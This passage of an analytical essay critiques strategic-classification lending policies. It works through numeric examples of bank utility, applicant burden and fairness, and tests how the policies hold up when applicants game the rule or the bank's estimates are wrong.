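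These results all concern what an institution would gain by disclosing, or what would happen if it did. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that institutions shouldn't be left to decide whether to disclose, because their claims about gaming and trade secrets can hide self-interest. The 2020 model leaves this decision to the bank, since k is the number of explanations it is willing to give. The policy behind "reach value 1" shows why this could be a problem. It turns away people with a 0.7 chance of repaying while accepting others with a 0.4 chance, and it is profitable only if the people it turns away don't find out.

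Cofone and Strandburg propose that institutions disclose different information to different audiences. An institution could start by publishing its error rates and how its decisions differ across social groups, which would neither help applicants game the system nor reveal trade secrets. If the figures looked suspicious, the institution would have to justify them or disclose more.

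## Who gains, who pays, and what if the effort is only gaming?

In the three-value case, any policy that earns the bank more than accepting everyone leaves applicants worse off on average. A person's net benefit is their chance of acceptance minus the cost of changing their features. Tsirtsis gives only the bank's results for this case, but the applicants' results can be calculated from his numbers.

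| Policy | Bank's utility | Net benefit for people starting at values 1, 2, 3 | Average net benefit | Defaults per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept everyone | 0.48 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 42 |
| accept values 1 and 2 | 0.63 | 1, 1, 0.7 | 0.85 | 27 |
| accept value 1, and value 2 with probability 0.7 | 0.66 | 1, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.58 | 10.5 |

The lottery in the last row is the best policy for the bank, but the people least likely to repay lose the most under it. They all pay 0.3 to reach value 2, where the bank rejects 30% of them. So 15 out of every 100 applicants improve their finances and still get no loan.

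Accepting values 1 and 2 raises the bank's utility by 0.15 out of a possible 0.18, while applicants' average net benefit falls by 0.15, compared with 0.42 under the lottery. Utility counts repaid loans and net benefit counts chances of acceptance, so weighing one against the other requires a judgment about what a loan is worth to an applicant. But even a bank that cared little about its applicants would prefer accepting values 1 and 2 to the lottery, as long as it valued a unit of net benefit at more than about a ninth of a repaid loan.

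### Do more people get accepted?

The credit card experiment seems to give a better result. If nobody adapts, the plain threshold rule accepts half the people. Tsirtsis finds that, once people have responded, his policies accept more than half at every cost level he tries.

However, this compares people who adapt with people who don't. If the bank published the plain threshold rule, people would adapt to that too. Everyone would do at least as well as under the optimal policy, and the bank would accept at least as many people. The optimal policy never accepts anyone whose outcome probability is below γ, and the plain threshold rule always accepts everyone else. So whatever feature value a person moves to under the optimal policy, they could move there under the plain threshold rule with the same effort and at least the same chance of acceptance. The rise above one half therefore comes from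 people knowing the rule and responding to it, and optimizing the rule can reduce that rise but not increase it.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) show a similar conflict. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who would repay must bear to be sure of acceptance. For a broad class of costs, they prove that if an institution makes its decisions more accurate by raising its cutoff to counter gaming, the social burden must rise. The best cutoff for the institution imposes the highest burden of any cutoff worth considering, so they recommend an intermediate cutoff.

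Their model assumes that changing features never affects anyone's real chance of repaying, so it leaves out the benefit that Gomez Rodriguez's group cares about most. But some people bear a burden even when improvement is real. Out of 100 applicants in the three-value case, 50 start at value 3, and 20 of those 50 would repay a loan without changing anything. If the bank accepts only values 1 and 2, those 20 have to pay down debt before they can get one.

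The burden can also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the cutoff therefore widens the gap between the two groups' burdens, assuming that each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain. The gap grows further if raising a score is harder for one group, for example because lower wages make it harder to pay off debt. Suppose each step in the three-value case subtracted 0.6 from some people's benefit instead of 0.3. If the bank accepted everyone, this would make no difference. If it accepted only values 1 and 2, those people would have a net benefit of 0.4 if they started at value 3, compared with 0.7 for everyone else who started at that value.

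### Does the extra effort pay off for applicants?

Tsirtsis acknowledges that his policies burden people now, but argues that improvement may spare them a larger burden later. An employee who had to learn more to get a job may be less likely to lose it for poor performance. He compares the policies to taxes on tobacco, unhealthy food and high-emission vehicles, which also burden people now for the sake of later benefits.

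The three-value case shows roughly how large the later losses would have to be. Suppose a default harms a borrower D times as much as getting the loan benefits them. Accepting values 1 and 2 prevents 15 defaults per 100 applicants and lowers average net benefit by 0.15, so applicants benefit overall if D is greater than 1. The lottery is better for them than accepting values 1 and 2 only if D is greater than about 1.64. A default in which someone loses their home could easily be that harmful.

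But if people took such losses into account, they wouldn't need the bank's encouragement. Moving up one step costs 0.3 and lowers the risk of default by 0.3, so anyone who knew that D was greater than 1 would move up even if the bank accepted everyone. Tsirtsis's defense therefore works best if people overlook or underestimate later losses, although his model otherwise treats them as rational. Tobacco taxes are a reasonable comparison, since many smokers underestimate the harm to themselves. Taxes on high-emission vehicles are a weaker one, because they mainly protect other people.

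Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez make a similar argument for recommending the change that most improves a person's chance of repaying, even when an easier change would get them accepted. They say this is likely to leave the person better off in the long term, and cite a chart in their appendix.

The chart doesn't show this. It plots the average effort people need to follow their explanations, which is higher under the group's methods than under methods that look for explanations that take little effort to follow. It doesn't measure well-being. It doesn't measure improvement either, because the experiment uses artificial data in which effort and outcome probabilities are random and unrelated. The thesis repeats the argument without referring to the chart.

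They also give an example from the credit card data. A student under 25 has a 16% risk of default, slightly too high for the bank to accept her. The explanation requiring the least effort would have her cut her monthly bill by about $150 and limit high spending to two months in every six, which would lower her risk to 13%. The group's method asks her to cut the bill by about $400 and limit high spending to one month, which would lower it to 11%. She might well be glad of the further reduction, but the bank doesn't tell her that it would also accept her after the smaller change. As Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez say, the example is only an anecdote, and its figures are a model's predictions.

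Explanations are easier to defend if the bank keeps the plain threshold rule. People who would otherwise get no explanation learn of a change that would get them accepted, and they make it only if it is worth it to them, so nobody loses in the model. Applicants lose only when the bank also changes its policy to reject people it would otherwise have accepted.

### What if people are gaming the rule?

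All of this assumes that people who change their features really become more likely to repay. Miller and colleagues point out that such assumptions easily fail. For example, they cite evidence suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, even though it sounds plausible that it would.

Their proof that encouraging improvement requires causal knowledge starts with a hypothetical method. Given some data and how hard each change is to make, the method either finds a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. An employer who rewards open-source contributions could use it to find out whether contributing improves skill. The employer would treat skill as the outcome and specify that people can change only their contributions. Contributions would have to cause skill if the method found a rule that raised it, and skill would have to cause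 contributions if the method reported that no such rule exists.

Repeating this for every pair of directly linked features would reveal the direction of every causal link. Observational data generally can't reveal these directions, so no such method can work from those data alone. The argument holds even if people aren't perfectly rational, as long as they respond approximately as well as they could.

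Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to costs, and name an early version of the group's paper as an example. The dynamic program requires costs that rise with the outcome probability, and a bank can't know that they do unless it already knows which changes make people more likely to repay. It could learn this through experiments, though not through observation alone. For example, it could help a random group of customers pay off some debt and see whether they repaid later loans more often than others.

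Tsirtsis uses the credit card data to test how much gaming his policies can withstand. When someone changes their features, he sets their chance of repaying to a weighted average of the chances at the old and new values. The change is pure gaming if all the weight is on the old values, and an entirely real improvement if it is all on the new ones. He draws the weights at random for each possible move and repeats the test with more and more gaming. The utility of the policy found by the one-at-a-time search falls, but it stays higher than that of both threshold rules unless nearly every change is gaming.

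This is encouraging, but the test may be easier than reality because the random weights are unrelated to how hard each change is to make. In the test, easy changes are as likely to be genuine as hard ones. In reality, the easiest way to be accepted may also be the least genuine.

The three-value case is much less forgiving. Suppose that only a share v of each apparent gain is real. If v is 0.5, a person who moves from value 3 to value 2 raises their chance of repaying from 0.4 to 0.55 instead of 0.7. Tsirtsis doesn't make this calculation, but his numbers give the following utilities:

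- **Accept everyone:** 0.48, since nobody moves.
- **Accept values 1 and 2:** 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.3v) = 0.48 + 0.15v.
- **The lottery:** 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.3v) + 0.5 × 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.3v) = 0.435 + 0.225v.

The lottery beats accepting everyone only if v is above 0.2, and beats accepting values 1 and 2 only if v is above 0.6. It rejects 15% of applicants, all of whom would have been profitable from the start, so it needs a lot of real improvement to make up for the lost profit.

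The bank never earns less by accepting values 1 and 2 than by accepting everyone, because it ends up lending to the same people. But if v is 0, it earns no more, and half of the applicants lose 0.3 for nothing, which a bank that looked only at its own profits would have no reason to notice.

The credit card policies probably hold up better because half of the people in that experiment start below γ. The bank loses money on these people when they game their way past a cutoff, so a stricter policy can protect it from those losses. In the three-value case, everyone is profitable from the start, so there are no such losses to protect against.

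Other researchers build the distinction between gaming and improvement into the model. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) separates features that cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it, and allows for unobserved causes. Its learning algorithm accounts for how people will change their features and how those changes will affect their outcomes. The algorithm is designed for accurate predictions rather than profit.

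### What if the bank is wrong about people?

The bank also needs to know what each change would cost. Using the credit card data, Tsirtsis adds random errors to the costs before running the search and, in a separate test, to the outcome probabilities. The largest errors are about the size of the spread of the true values. Utility falls as the errors grow, but the policy still beats both threshold rules unless the errors are exceptionally large.

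Random errors partly cancel out, however, so these tests show little about a bank that underestimates every cost. In the three-value case, a bank that underestimates the cost of moving from value 2 to value 1 by only 0.01 earns a little less than it would by accepting everyone, much as it does when it sets the lottery slightly too high. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that their algorithms would work better with a reliable way to estimate costs from data.

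A decision maker might not know everything people can do. Tang, Ho and Liu, in *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior*, consider a teacher who grades students on exams and homework. The teacher knows that students can study, which improves both scores, or copy their homework, which improves only the homework score. They might also do something the teacher hasn't thought of, such as hiring a tutor. The teacher can still be sure that students will choose an unknown option only if it is at least as good for them as the known ones. This limits how badly a grading rule can turn out.

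Tang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any grading rule there is a linear rule that does at least as well in the worst case. A linear rule adds up the scores with fixed weights. But finding the best linear rule is NP-hard in general. Their rules assign scores instead of chances of acceptance, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the bank.

Still, a linear policy does well in the three-value case if some people don't respond. Suppose the bank accepts value 3 with probability 0.4, so that the chance of acceptance falls by 0.3 at each step. People at value 3 now get 0.4 whether they stay or move to value 2, and under the tie rule they move. The policy therefore earns the same 0.66 as the lottery when everyone responds, but it loses less when they don't:

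| Acceptance probability at values 1, 2, 3 | Everyone responds | Half respond | Nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0.7, 0 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 1, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

If only half of the people respond, the bank gains almost nothing from any of these policies, and the supposedly optimal policy is the worst of the four. A bank can't expect everyone to know its policy and respond rationally from the first day. Milli and colleagues describe how self-published romance authors used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Since such knowledge spreads gradually, they suggest that institutions raise their cutoffs gradually too.

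The outcome probabilities may also be wrong because the credit card data cover only people who already had a card, a problem that Tsirtsis's random errors don't capture. If the bank accepted some of these people despite weak finances, it may have seen other strengths that the data don't record. Rejected applicants with the same recorded features might then be less likely to repay than these cardholders.

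If the bank uses a lottery to choose among the people at value 2, those it accepts are representative of everyone there, so it can learn the true outcome probability from their repayments. It could also detect gaming this way. Under the bank's optimal policy, everyone who ends up at value 2 started at value 3. If they repaid 55% of the time instead of the expected 70%, the bank would learn that only half of their improvement was real.
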